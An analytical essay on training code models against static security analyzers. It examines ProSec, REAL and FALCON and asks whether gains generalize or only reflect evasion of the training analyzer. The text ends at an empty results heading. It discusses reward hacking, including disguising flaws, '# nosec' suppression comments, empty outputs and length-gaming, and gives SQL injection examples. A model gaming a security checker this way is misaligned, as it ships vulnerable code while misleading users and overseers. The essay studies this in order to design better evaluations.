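# Do code models trained against one security analyzer write secure code that other analyzers, other weakness classes and human reviewers accept?

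## How an analyzer trains a code model, and three ways to test what the model learned

A static analyzer, or analyzer for short, is a program that reads source code without running it and reports likely security weaknesses. Software teams usually run analyzers on human-written code before release. Researchers now also use them to train language models that write code. The model writes a program, the analyzer checks it, and training raises the probability of programs that pass. This is cheap because the check needs no security expert. But each analyzer has a fixed set of rules, which do not fully define secure code. A model trained this way may learn to write secure code in general, or it may learn only to avoid one analyzer's warnings. To find out which, researchers need a test that was not part of the training. They can use another analyzer, check for weakness classes that the training left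 out, or have human reviewers judge the code.

### Late-2026 tests of model-written code

Models still write many insecure programs when nobody asks them for secure ones. Veracode, which sells analyzers, has published a series of tests since July 2025. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the average model passed the security check on 56% of tasks, up from 55% when the series began, while AI had come to write roughly half of all committed code. The October edition showed the first real rise. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) gives an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%, so even they left a known flaw in more than a quarter of their programs. The July leader, GPT-5.5, had reached 68% (Veracode, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, 2026).

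Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test that Veracode grades with its own analyzer. In each of 80 tasks, a model completes a function from a comment that does not mention security. The tasks cover four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw, with five tasks for each combination of language and flaw. Every function has both a secure and an insecure solution. The update mentions no second grader, so a pass means that one vendor's tool found no flaw. Another tool or a reviewer might also accept some of the code that fails.

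The averages also need some caution. Vonk found that the 18 model scores from October do average 62.1%, but the scores for the four kinds of flaw average 50.4% and those for the four languages average 52.9%. All three averages should agree, because every model attempted every task and each pairing of flaw and language had five tasks. They disagreed in the spring too, when Veracode reported 55% overall but its breakdowns averaged 49% by flaw and 51.5% by language. Veracode does not explain the gap, though the figures may come from different sets of models. It also tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the six-point rise may come from the addition of stronger models.

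The pass rates for individual flaws have changed much less than the headline figure. Between July and October, the rate rose from 87% to 87.4% for cryptography and from 83% to 83.7% for SQL injection (an attack on database queries). It rose from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a stranger's text as code, and from 12% to 12.6% for log injection, where a user's text can forge entries in a log file. Veracode's explanation is that models recognize local patterns, such as a standard encryption library, but fail where they would have to follow a user's input across several lines or files. Vonk adds that log injection has no ready-made safe function to call. Both points matter for training against an analyzer, because a single local pattern is presumably the easiest thing for a model to learn that way.

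A test outside the Veracode series also found a wide gap between working code and secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study in which Ilya Kabanov gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 200 tasks from two established security benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task made likely. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study and states that it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

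### What an analyzer checks

Veracode sorts flaws by their number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of weakness classes that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains. A weakness is a kind of defect, and a vulnerability is an instance of one that an attacker can exploit. SQL injection is CWE-89 and log injection is CWE-117. The list groups narrow classes under broader ones, so CWE-89 falls under injection, CWE-74.

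A short Python program shows what CWE-89 looks like. It serves a web page that looks up a user by name:

```python
@app.route("/user")
def find_user():
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return str(db.execute(query).fetchall())
```

The program pastes the visitor's text into the database command. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true of every row, and the page returns the whole table. The standard repair is a parameterized query:

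```python
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return str(db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall())
```

Now the command is a constant. The database receives the name separately and treats it as data whatever characters it contains.

Analyzers detect the first version in two main ways. Bandit, an open-source analyzer for Python, and Semgrep, which handles many languages, rely largely on pattern rules. They parse the file into a syntax tree and search it for the shape each rule describes, here a string that begins like an SQL command and joins onto a variable. They report each match as a finding, which consists of a rule and a line number. CodeQL, which GitHub maintains, is best known for data-flow analysis. Its rule for SQL injection lists sources (where outside input enters, such as `request.args`), sinks (where that input can do damage, such as `db.execute`) and sanitizers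 (steps that make it harmless). CodeQL follows the value from `request.args` into `name`, then into `query` and then into the database call, and reports a finding if no sanitizer lies on the path.

The boundary between tools is not strict. Semgrep also accepts source-and-sink rules, and Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review*, wrote such rules for C programs. The boundary between methods matters more, because the two can disagree about the same line. Suppose the programmer assembles the query by joining a list:

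```python
    query = "".join(["SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '", name, "'"])
```

The resulting string is identical, so the vulnerability is the same. A pattern rule that lists only plus signs and format strings will miss it, while a data-flow rule that follows values through `join` will report it. A pattern rule may also flag a query that the program builds from two constants, even though no visitor can influence them. The parameterized version passes under both methods.

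*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 analyzers from the research literature. Of these, 169 use data-flow analysis and 40 use pattern matching. Together the tools address 161 CWEs, but a single tool addresses 2.75 on average. Of the tools that track data, 53 do so only within one procedure, so they can lose track of a value that passes through a helper function. Coverage also varies by weakness, with 32 tools detecting SQL injection and 12 detecting improper access control (CWE-284). Commercial and widely used open-source tools have much broader rule sets than the average research prototype, so the survey's averages do not apply to them, but their coverage is probably uneven in a similar way.

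That imbalance exists because an injection flaw is a path or shape in the code that one rule can describe for all programs, while a missing authorization check leaves no such pattern to match. The repaired program above still lets any visitor read any user's full record, and whether that is a flaw depends on who should see the record, which isn't specified in the code. Some analyzers look for missing access checks, but they need a policy, or a guess at one, to compare the code with. Logic flaws are even harder to detect. For example, the code for a shop that accepts a negative quantity and pays the customer the difference may contain no suspicious call. An analyzer's finding also doesn't prove that the code is vulnerable, and Hermann and colleagues found only one paper that used exploitability as a measure of its tool's success.

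### Three routes from findings to training

The training analyzer is the security analyzer that supplies findings during training. Those findings can enter training at three points, and the model gets different information from each.

The simplest method is to filter the data used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected examples. Researchers collect programs, run the analyzer on them, discard those with findings and train the model to reproduce the rest. The training data therefore excludes the flawed programs and doesn't identify which features made the others pass. Because people or other models wrote these programs for ordinary reasons, few will contain strange tricks for suppressing the analyzer's findings.

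In preference training, researchers take two programs for the same task, one with a finding and one without, and train the model to favor the clean one. A common loss function is −log σ(β(Δ_clean − Δ_flawed)). Each Δ is the log-probability that the model in training assigns to a program, minus the log-probability that the starting model assigned to it. σ is the logistic function, and β controls how tightly the training holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the clean program gains probability relative to the flawed one. If the two programs differ only in the parameterized query, the training targets that difference. If they also differ in length, comments or behavior, the model may learn any of those differences instead.

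In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, each program receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring programs more probable. A simple reward is r = T × S, where T is 1 if the program passes its functional tests and 0 otherwise, and S is 1 if the analyzer reports nothing and 0 otherwise. Without T, an empty file would earn the full reward because it has no findings. The model can still earn the reward by dropping a feature that the tests don't exercise, or by building its query with `join`. Bandit also skips any line with the comment `# nosec` by default, so that programmers can suppress false alarms. Unless the researchers switch that off, adding the comment earns the same reward as repairing the flaw. Because the model searches over its own outputs, it can find such programs even if nobody wrote one for it to copy. Researchers call it overoptimization when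 the reward keeps rising while the security it stands for stalls or falls.

All three routes train the model to score well on the analyzer, so a good score from that analyzer is weak evidence that the code is secure. Akhond and colleagues describe this problem in their own experiment, which trained models to explain flaws rather than write code. Semgrep's rules labeled part of their data and would also check the finished system's explanations, so they warn that agreement between the explanations and the rules "is not independent evidence". The rules covered eight weakness classes. For others, including out-of-bounds reads and writes, they had to use the lines that programmers changed when fixing a bug as evidence. Fine-tuning raised one model's verdict accuracy from 4.8% to 96.6%, but every prompt already contained the verdict, so the figure measures how well the model restates an answer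 in the required format.

### General habits or one tool's rules

Training on one analyzer might teach secure coding in general, partly because different analyzers accept the same safe idioms. A parameterized query passes Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, and it would also satisfy a human reviewer, because it removes the cause of SQL injection. If the standard repair is the easiest way to avoid a finding, a model trained against one tool will learn to write code that every tool accepts.

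The other reason is that the model may already have learned the repair. Language models are trained on security advisories and documentation along with much careless code, and further training may only need to draw out the secure coding knowledge. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, tested this idea without any training. They used one model to identify the CWEs that could arise in a coding task, checked these against a catalog, and added short descriptions and remedies to the task before giving it to the model writing the code. On CWEval, a benchmark that runs both functional and security tests, the share of programs that passed both rose from 49.7% to 69.6%. On a second benchmark, CyberNative, 33.9% of programs were safe with a general instruction to write secure code, 91.2% with the task-specific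 warnings, and 88.0% with only the CWE numbers and names.

That is good evidence that the models have the knowledge, since a CWE's name does not include its remedy. It is less clear evidence that they have general habits of secure coding. When Xu and colleagues replaced the relevant CWEs with random ones, the rate was 44.2%. The models applied their knowledge of a weakness mainly when something pointed to it. Training on an analyzer's findings might work in the same way, teaching the model to avoid the CWEs on that analyzer's list while it introduces others as often as before.

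The case for the narrower hypothesis starts with the reward, which changes only when a listed pattern disappears. A program missing an authorization check scores the same as one with the check, so training does not favor including it, and may even favor omitting it if the extra code makes a functional test fail. Repairing a listed pattern and disguising it also earn the same score. Which one the model ends up doing depends on which it produces more readily at the start and on how long training runs.

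A model trained against one security analyzer may learn to repair the flaws that the analyzer checks for and ignore all others, which makes it useful but limited. It may instead learn to hide those flaws from the analyzer without repairing them. This makes it worse than an untrained model, because the analyzer no longer detects its flaws.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A held-out analyzer grades the programs but took no part in training. If the model has learned general habits of secure coding, the held-out analyzer should report fewer findings, and if it has learned only to disguise flaws, the number should hardly change. This test can mislead when the model has learned to fix only the flaws that the training analyzer checks for. Analyzers share many rules, so the held-out analyzer may report fewer findings for that model too.

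In a hypothetical set of 100 flawed programs, analyzers A and B both flag 60, B alone flags another 20, and neither flags the last 20. Researchers train a model against A, and it learns to repair exactly the flaws that A reports. B then flags 20 programs instead of 80, a fall of 75%. A study could present this as strong improvement under an independent tool, even though there was no transfer, meaning no improvement on anything that A does not detect. The table compares this model with three others.

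| Model | Programs A flags | Programs B flags | Flaws left among the 20 that only B flagged | Flaws left in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Hides A's flaws, repairs nothing | 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Repairs A's flaws only | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Repairs A's flaws and half of the others | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

B's total reveals which model hides flaws, because that model's total stays at 80. The total differs little between the last two models, falling by 75% for one and 87.5% for the other. Of the 20 programs that only B flagged, the first of these models repaired none and the second repaired half. Those 20 programs are the test of transfer, and a study that reports only B's total leaves out the result.

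A trained model writes new programs instead of correcting the old ones, so to run the test on a real model, researchers would have to select the tasks on which the untrained model drew findings from B alone and have both models attempt those tasks again. The untrained model has to repeat them because its output varies between attempts, and tasks selected for a bad first result will look better the second time even without training. A simpler method is to count, over all tasks, only the findings from those of B's rules that have no counterpart in A. Both methods also require functional tests, because a model that writes less code will usually have fewer findings of every kind.

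Held-out CWEs are weakness classes that appear in neither the training data nor the reward. The general-habits hypothesis predicts a gain on them and the one-tool hypothesis predicts none, but the strength of the evidence depends on how far the held-out class is from the trained ones. Command injection, where a visitor's text ends up in an operating-system command, is in the same family as SQL injection, and the repair for both is to keep data separate from commands. A model trained on SQL injection that improves on command injection has therefore generalized a little. Improvement on weak encryption or missing authorization would be much stronger evidence of general habits, because no single idiom fixes both those weaknesses and injection. Xu and colleagues' result with random CWEs gives some reason to expect less transfer to these more distant classes.

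Human reviewers can find the flaws in the 20 programs that neither analyzer flags, and so can exploit tests that attack the running program, if someone has written the right attack. A model that learned general habits should produce fewer of these flaws, while one that learned only A's rules should leave all 20. Reviewers miss things and disagree with one another, and how closely their judgments match an analyzer's findings should be measured rather than assumed. But unlike the rules, they can take into account what the program is for. In the lookup page above, a reviewer would ask who may read the record. A model with general habits would have added a check on the visitor's permission, or at least a comment that one was needed, even though no finding during training had rewarded this.

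## ProSec and REAL: trained and graded by the same analyzer

Two methods presented at machine learning conferences in 2025 used a security analyzer's findings to train code models. ProSec (ICML) turned the findings into preference pairs, and REAL (NeurIPS) turned them into a reward for reinforcement learning. Both reported large gains in security, but each measured those gains with the same analyzer that supplied its training signal, which limits what we can conclude from them.

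### How ProSec builds its preference pairs

Public repositories contain few security fixes that a model could learn from. In *ProSec*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that this scarcity limits methods that train on real vulnerabilities. They instead get the model to write flawed programs and then have it repair them.

The project's code repository, PurCL's *ProSec*, describes the steps. A separate language model writes coding instructions for one pairing of a CWE and a programming language, such as CWE-89 in Python. Each instruction describes a task in which that weakness is easy to introduce. For SQL injection, it might ask for a search page where staff can combine any number of filters, because the quickest way to write such a page is to concatenate strings. A clustering step reduces each pairing to 2,000 instructions. The model to be trained then answers both these instructions and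 the original ones, which aren't designed to invite the weakness.

A detector scans the answers to the risky instructions. If the detector flags a program, the model receives a prompt to fix it, and the detector scans the fix too. A flagged program and a fix that passes the second scan form one pair for preference training.

The model could often repair its code once the prompt named the weakness. Likewise, in the prompting experiments of Xu, Wu and colleagues, giving the number and name of a CWE produced most of the available improvement. ProSec therefore needs to train the model to write a parameterized query without a reminder, not teach it what one is. Taking both programs from the same model also helps, because a program and its repair differ in fewer incidental ways than two programs by different authors.

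However, the second scan cannot distinguish a repaired flaw from one the analyzer no longer detects. Such hidden flaws are probably uncommon because the prompt asks for a repair, but no later step in the pipeline would remove them, and preference training would teach the model to favor code that contains them.

The last step mixes the pairs with code that the model wrote for the harmless instructions. Without such code, training can reduce the number of findings by making the model worse at programming. In one of ProSec's ablations (training runs that change one ingredient of the method), the share of vulnerable programs fell to 5.92%, but utility, the score on ordinary coding tasks, also fell, to 15.28%.

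### The detector behind ProSec's results

The main results come from PurpleLlama, a Meta benchmark that tests whether models write insecure code. It measures the vulnerable-code ratio, the share of generated programs in which its detector finds a weakness. CodeLlama-7B, an open model from Meta, had a ratio of 52.04% before further training. Training on data from SafeCoder, an earlier method that learns from security fixes in public repositories, lowered it to 40.33%. ProSec lowered it to 26.04%, half the original figure. Xu, Su and colleagues describe their models as up to 35.4% more secure than SafeCoder's, which is the relative fall from 40.33% to 26.04%.

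ProSec uses the same detector to check its training data and to grade the model's answers on the benchmark. PurCL's repository includes its own copy of Purple Llama, and scripts from that copy run both scans. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), who call the tool the Insecure Code Detector in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, also used it to write the test. They ran it over a large collection of open-source code and built a prompt from the lines around each finding. The same set of rules was therefore used to select the test prompts, pick out the flawed training programs, approve their repairs and grade the answers.

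Most of those rules are the kind that a small rewrite of the code can evade. The 189 rules cover 50 CWEs in eight languages. Bhatt and colleagues wrote some as Semgrep rules, some for weggli (a pattern-search tool for C and C++), and the rest as regular expressions, which match text without parsing the program. They had good reason to use these formats, since language models often produce fragments that a stricter tool would reject. They state that the detector looks for insecure coding practices, meaning risky styles, rather than specific vulnerabilities.

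To check the detector, they labeled 50 model answers per language by hand. Of the programs it flagged, 96% were insecure (its precision), and it caught 79% of all the insecure programs (its recall). These figures are respectable, but they come from models that had not been trained against the detector. Such training favors any program that passes, including insecure ones that the rules miss, so recall may fall.

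The share of programs still insecure after ProSec depends on what training did to the flaws the detector misses, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the two accuracy figures hold for CodeLlama-7B before training. The detector flags 52% of programs. About 50% of all programs are flagged and insecure, and another 13% are insecure but missed, so about 63% are insecure. After ProSec, the detector flags 26%, and at the same precision 25% of all programs are flagged and insecure. If training left the missed 13% alone, 38% of programs are still insecure. If it reduced them in proportion, 32% are. If the model learned only to write the same flaws in forms the detector misses, 63% are still insecure, and the detector's recall has dropped from 79% to 40%. The published ratio would be 26.04% in all three cases. The design of the training makes the last case unlikely, since the model was imitating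 its own attempts at repair, but the score alone can't rule that case out.

SafeCoder's training examples did not pass through the Insecure Code Detector, so the benchmark is closer to a held-out grader for SafeCoder, and its fall of almost 12 points is some evidence of transfer. ProSec's further 14-point fall beyond SafeCoder's may reflect better training data or practice on the grader's own rules. Probably both contributed, but the benchmark score doesn't show how much each did.

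Xu, Su and colleagues tested 38 pairings of language and CWE, which they chose because SafeCoder's training data also covered them. This made the comparison fair to SafeCoder, since both methods had trained on every weakness tested. But the main result includes no held-out CWEs, so it isn't evidence of secure coding habits that extend to other weaknesses.

The prompts are also open to doubt. *SeCodePLT* (2024), a benchmark paper by Yang, Nie and colleagues, argues that the detector's false alarms became test cases, and that a few lines taken from a codebase often look insecure only because their context is missing. On this account, some of the prompts have little to do with security.

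ProSec also measured security and utility on separate tasks. Xu, Su and colleagues report that their training does not harm utility, but both averages can look good even when few programs are both secure and correct. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation by AI, avoids standalone security rates for a similar reason: a broken program can count as secure. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, weighted each model's safety rate by its functional correctness and averaged the result over several benchmarks. CodeLlama-7B scored 20.0 untrained, 17.1 with SafeCoder and 11.6 with ProSec. On that measure, the training that halved the vulnerable-code ratio left the model producing less usable secure code than before, though Wu and colleagues were presenting a rival method and their setup differed from ProSec's.

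### REAL's source-to-sink detector

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the training method REAL in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They built their own detector because they found CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on their tasks and considered security tests too narrow and too laborious to write for every problem. The detector covers 18 CWEs, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and missing authorization.

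Most of the detector's checks trace data from sources to sinks, as CodeQL's rules do. To check for SQL injection, the detector first rewrites the program in static single assignment form, where each variable is assigned exactly once. If the code assigns to `query` three times, the rewritten version has three separate variables, which makes it clear which value reaches which line. The detector can then trace user input into a database call even when the program builds the string with `join`, provided it treats `join` as passing its input along.

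The analysis takes the order of statements into account but not the place from which a function was called. This short program shows the effect:

```python
def quote(text):
    return "'" + text + "'"

a = quote(request.args["name"])
b = quote("admin")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = " + b)
```

The query uses only `b`, which comes from a constant, so no visitor can influence it. But a detector that merges all calls to `quote` marks everything the function returns as unsafe once any call receives outside input, so it flags a harmless line.

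Yao and colleagues accept false alarms of this kind. They write that other tools are designed for precision, while theirs is meant to catch more vulnerabilities and so steer the model toward code that is easier to reason about. This makes sense in reinforcement learning, because the model can find a flaw that the detector misses and repeat it thousands of times. A false alarm does less harm, since the model can usually write the same feature in a plainer way. But when the same detector is used for grading, a model that has learned to avoid harmless constructions will score better without writing more secure code.

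Yao and colleagues explain the rules for SQL injection in detail and state that the same principles apply to other weaknesses, with heuristics to recognize when a program has cleaned its input. But they do not explain what serves as source and sink for missing authorization, where the defect is the absence of a check.

### A reward with two parts

The reward adds a security term to a functional one:

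r = α·r_quality + (1 − α)·r_function

Here r_quality is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise, r_function is the fraction of unit tests that the program passes, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two. A program that does not run receives −1 instead.

Yao and colleagues added the second term because, in early experiments that trained on the detector's verdict alone, the model learned to produce empty code or comments. Those experiments used prompts from PurpleLlama, the benchmark that graded ProSec, and its main score would also rate an empty answer as secure. Bhatt and colleagues had foreseen that unusable code could do well on their benchmark, so they also reported a score for how closely the answer resembles the original human code.

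The product T × S is zero unless a program both works and passes the analyzer, but a sum also rewards programs that do only one of these. Yao and colleagues describe the two signals as averaged, which corresponds to α = 0.5. With that setting, a program that passes every functional test but has one finding gets 0.5, and so does a program that runs and has no findings but fails every test. Only a program that passes every test and has no findings gets 1. Suppose a model's program passes eight tests out of ten and has a finding, for a reward of 0.4. If the model rewrites it so that the finding disappears but three more tests fail, the reward rises to 0.75. The sum gives the model a signal to learn from early in training, when hardly any program succeeds at both, but it also rewards removing a finding in ways that break features.

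Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. They also penalized each model for drifting far from its starting point.

### REAL's results on SecCodePLT+

The main security benchmark, SecCodePLT+, combines the tasks from *SeCodePLT* with REAL's detector. It has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. All scores in the detector column come from the same detector that supplied REAL's reward.

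| Training of the 7B model | Passes functional tests | Passes the detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning on safe reference solutions | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Reward from functional tests only | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Reward from the detector only | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Reward with security tests in place of the detector | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| REAL | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

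The detector pass rate rose from 0.39 to 0.83 and the joint rate from 0.11 to 0.62. With 164 test tasks, chance cannot explain differences this large. But the joint rate overstates the progress in security, because it also rises when more programs work. The share of programs that passed the functional tests grew 2.5 times. Among those working programs, the share that also passed the detector grew 2.2 times, from 37% to 81%. The 5.6-fold increase in the joint rate is the product of these two factors, and the larger one, the gain in working programs, is unrelated to security.

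The rows with a single reward show that the two reward terms have separate effects. Training on functional tests alone left the detector pass rate slightly below that of the untrained model. On SafeSQL, a smaller set of tasks that Yao and colleagues built around SQL injection, the same training lowered the 7B model's pass rate from 88% to 6%. Functional tests don't reward a model for keeping a parameterized query, and here something about them evidently favored the unsafe version. So a team that trains a code model only to pass tests may make it less secure, at least as this detector measures it. REAL's 100% on SafeSQL is impressive, but at that score the detector can't distinguish a very good model from one that has found the gaps in its rules.

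One of Yao and colleagues' examples shows a model learning a real repair. Early in training, the smallest model pasted user input into an SQL query and also misread the task, writing AND instead of OR. Later it used placeholders but kept the wrong logic. By the end it used the right logic and also converted a price limit to a number before using it. Any competent reviewer would accept those changes. They are also expected for SQL injection, because Python's database library makes the safe form about as short as the unsafe one. This is a single example, and most of the other 17 CWEs have no repair that simple.

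The model in the fine-tuning row learned to imitate the benchmark's safe reference solutions. It passed 87% of the functional tests, but the detector accepted only 51% of its programs. The model may have copied the function of the reference solutions without their safeguards, or the detector may reject a lot of safe code, as one would expect from a tool that tolerates false alarms. Running the detector on the reference solutions would help to decide between these explanations, but Yao and colleagues do not report that result. If false alarms are the main cause, part of REAL's lead over fine-tuning (0.83 against 0.51) comes from learning which code the detector accepts.

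It is also unclear how much the test tasks differed from the training tasks. *SeCodePLT* starts from seed tasks that people wrote or validated. A language model rephrases each description, and small programs rename variables and functions or reorder interchangeable instructions. After a filter removes variants that are too similar, each seed produces up to ten tasks. Yao and colleagues do not say whether they kept the variants of a seed together when they divided the tasks. If they divided them at random, a test task from a seed with ten variants would have about seven of the other variants in the training set. The functional scores are consistent with such overlap. Training on a few hundred examples raised the 7B model's score from 30% to 87%, which is a lot to learn about programming from so little data. However, the untrained model may often have failed only because it didn't know the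 conventions that the tests expect.

### The comparison with security tests

SecCodePLT+ and SafeSQL include security tests for every task, which run the program on hostile input and check what it does. Yao and colleagues trained one set of models with these tests in the reward and another with the detector, and concluded that the detector works better for training. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B model trained with the tests reached a joint rate of 0.32, and the one trained with the detector reached 0.62.

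But the detector graded both sets of models, and only one set had been trained to satisfy it. The result would probably have favored that set even if the two were equally secure, and might have done so even if the other were somewhat more secure. *SeCodePLT* takes the opposite view of the two methods and rates running the code as more precise than static rules, so the field had not agreed that the detector's verdict could be treated as the truth. The functional scores are a fairer comparison because both rewards included the same functional tests. The detector-trained model had a real lead there, 0.76 to 0.63.

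The comparison includes one valid test of transfer, although Yao and colleagues did not present it as one. The models trained on security tests were not trained against the detector, so it is a held-out grader for them. On SecCodePLT+, the pass rate under the detector rose from 0.39 to 0.47 for the 7B model and from 0.34 to 0.46 for the 3B model, and fell slightly for the smallest. On SafeSQL, the 3B model's pass rate rose from 0.46 to 0.88. Learning to write database queries that withstand attacks thus transferred strongly to a static check for the same flaw, but transfer across a wide range of CWEs was small. This difference makes sense if a parameterized query passes both graders, while for other weaknesses code that passes one often fails the other.

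Yao and colleagues had both the security tests and the detector-trained models, so they could have made the reverse measurement by running the tests on those models' code. That would have addressed the more important question of whether REAL's models write secure code, and a high score would have been good evidence that they do. The tests would still have favored the models trained on them, so a fair ranking of the two rewards needs a third grader that neither set of models was trained against.

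### What a same-analyzer score is good for

A good score from the training analyzer is still informative, because the training could have failed to produce one. An analyzer gives a crude signal, and REAL's detector returns only a yes or no for a whole program, without indicating which line is at fault. The model might have learned nothing from it, or might have lost its ability to program, as it did when the detector was the only reward. REAL shows that models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters can learn from such a signal and still pass more functional tests than before. ProSec shows that training a model on pairs of its own programs is enough to halve the rate of analyzer findings in its code.

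The scores also show that the learning carries over to new prompts, since neither study graded its models on the tasks they had trained on. ProSec provides the stronger evidence. A language model wrote its training instructions from descriptions of CWEs, while its test prompts came from lines of existing open-source code, so memorizing answers to the training instructions would have helped little on the test. REAL's test tasks came from the same benchmark as its training tasks and may closely resemble them.

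Programmers at a company that already runs the same analyzer on all its code before release will also have fewer findings to work through. Whether they will ship fewer vulnerabilities depends on whether the model fixed the flaws in its code or hid them from the analyzer. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these REAL's reward produces by training models on it again and grading them with security tests that were not part of the reward.

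## REAL's reward graded by hidden security tests: the FALCON experiment

Le and colleagues kept REAL's training tasks and functional reward and varied only the security term, using six versions that included REAL's own detector. They graded every model with the hidden security tests, which attack the finished program. This is the most direct test yet of models trained against a static detector, because an attack's success does not depend on whether an analyzer flags the code. They measured Func-Sec@1, the share of tasks for which a model's first program passes both the functional and the security tests.

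### Six security rewards on the same tasks

The tasks came from SecCodePLT+, again with 655 for training and 164 for testing. Le and colleagues extended the published REAL code, so they presumably ran the original detector and did not write their own version of it. They replaced PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each program with others that the model wrote for the same task. Here the model writes eight programs per task, and program i receives the advantage

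A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group of eight. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. Suppose all eight pass the functional tests and the detector flags five. The other three gain probability whether they repaired the flaw or disguised it. Each run went through the tasks 50 times, which gave the model 400 attempts at each one, so even a rare disguise had many chances to earn a reward.

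All six versions used the same formula:

r = (1 − λ)·r_func + λ·r_sec, with λ = 0.5

As in REAL, r_func is the fraction of unit tests that the program passes. Three versions of the reward took the security score r_sec from a single source: REAL's detector, a learned scorer called SecCodePRM, or Le and colleagues' method, FALCON. The other three each averaged the scores from two of these sources. Le and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on each version, with three random seeds.

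The experiment changes the grader but keeps the same weaknesses. Yao and colleagues count 17 CWEs in SecCodePLT+, and training and test tasks come from the same set. REAL's detector and FALCON's rules both cover all 17. SQL injection is probably not among them, since the count rises to 18 only when SafeSQL is included. If so, this test omits the flaw with the simplest repair.

### How FALCON judges a program

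FALCON starts with attack scripts. A language model writes short programs that call the function under test with hostile input, but don't state what a secure function should return. Writing new scripts for every generated program would have been too slow. Instead, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read the untrained model's solutions once and wrote a fixed set of scripts for each training task. A simplified script for a function that looks up users might be:

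```python
from lookup import find_user

result = find_user("x' OR '1'='1")
print("FALCON_OBSERVATION:", result)
```

A script can make secure code look vulnerable. It might replace the function with its own version, or fake a leak by opening a secret file itself and printing the contents. Nine rules reject such scripts before they run. The remaining scripts run in a sandbox, which produces a trace of the inputs, return values, errors, side effects and function calls. Three more rules use the trace to confirm that the script called the target function and that any suspicious event came from inside it. On a separate benchmark, where larger models wrote 24,515 scripts, these checks rejected 11%, most of them after the run.

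Fixed rules then check the trace. The first looks for a crash caused by a memory error, and 21 detectors then each look for the observable consequence of a weakness. The SQL injection detector fires if the hostile text appears in the query that reached the database and was not passed as a bound parameter. Assembling the query with `join` does not avoid detection, because the same string still reaches the database. The missing authorization detector fires if the function returns a marked record to a user whom the task does not authorize. It observes what the function returns, so it does not need to recognize that the code lacks an authorization check.

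The security score is 0 if any accepted script exposes a violation and 1 otherwise. A program therefore also scores 1 if the rules can't decide or if every script was rejected. FALCON can send undecided traces to a language model, but Le and colleagues left that step out of training to avoid false alarms, which would repeatedly penalize correct code and push the model toward defensive programs that work less well. Yao and colleagues had made the opposite choice.

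On CWEval, where the correct verdict for each attack is known, the fixed rules were right 97.5% of the time, compared with about 57% for CodeQL. They missed 2.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 2.3% of secure runs. The crash rule alone missed almost a third of the violations, so most of FALCON's advantage over a simple crash test comes from its 21 detectors.

Those figures measure how well FALCON judges attacks but not how well it finds them. With five to ten attack scripts per target, GPT-5.4 exposed a violation in 36% of the CWEval programs it attacked, and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, did so in 17%. An even smaller model wrote the attack scripts used in training, so FALCON's reward probably missed many flaws.

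### SecCodePRM, the learned scorer

SecCodePRM is a process reward model, which scores work step by step as well as at the end. To build it, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs of vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. They split each function into blocks at the blank lines and labeled a block of the vulnerable version as vulnerable if the fix changed it. The trained model scores each block as the probability that it is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable. The overall score is a weighted average of the block scores, with more weight on the riskier blocks.

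Yu and colleagues recommended the scorer as a reward for reinforcement learning but did not train a code model with it. They tested how well it detects vulnerabilities in complete and partial code, and how well it ranks programs written by a model. Using the scorer to choose the best of 20 programs from a 7B model gave a Func-Sec@1 of 42.86% on CWEval, compared with 32.65% when using the model's own probabilities. This is a much less demanding test of a scorer than training is, because the model that wrote the programs was never trained to score well on it.

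A learned scorer can also pick up flaws from its training data. Yu and colleagues found that in two large datasets the vulnerable examples were about three times as long as the secure ones. They excluded both datasets because the scorer might have learned to judge code by its length. A code model trained against such a scorer would probably have learned to write shorter programs to increase its reward.

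### Results on the hidden tests

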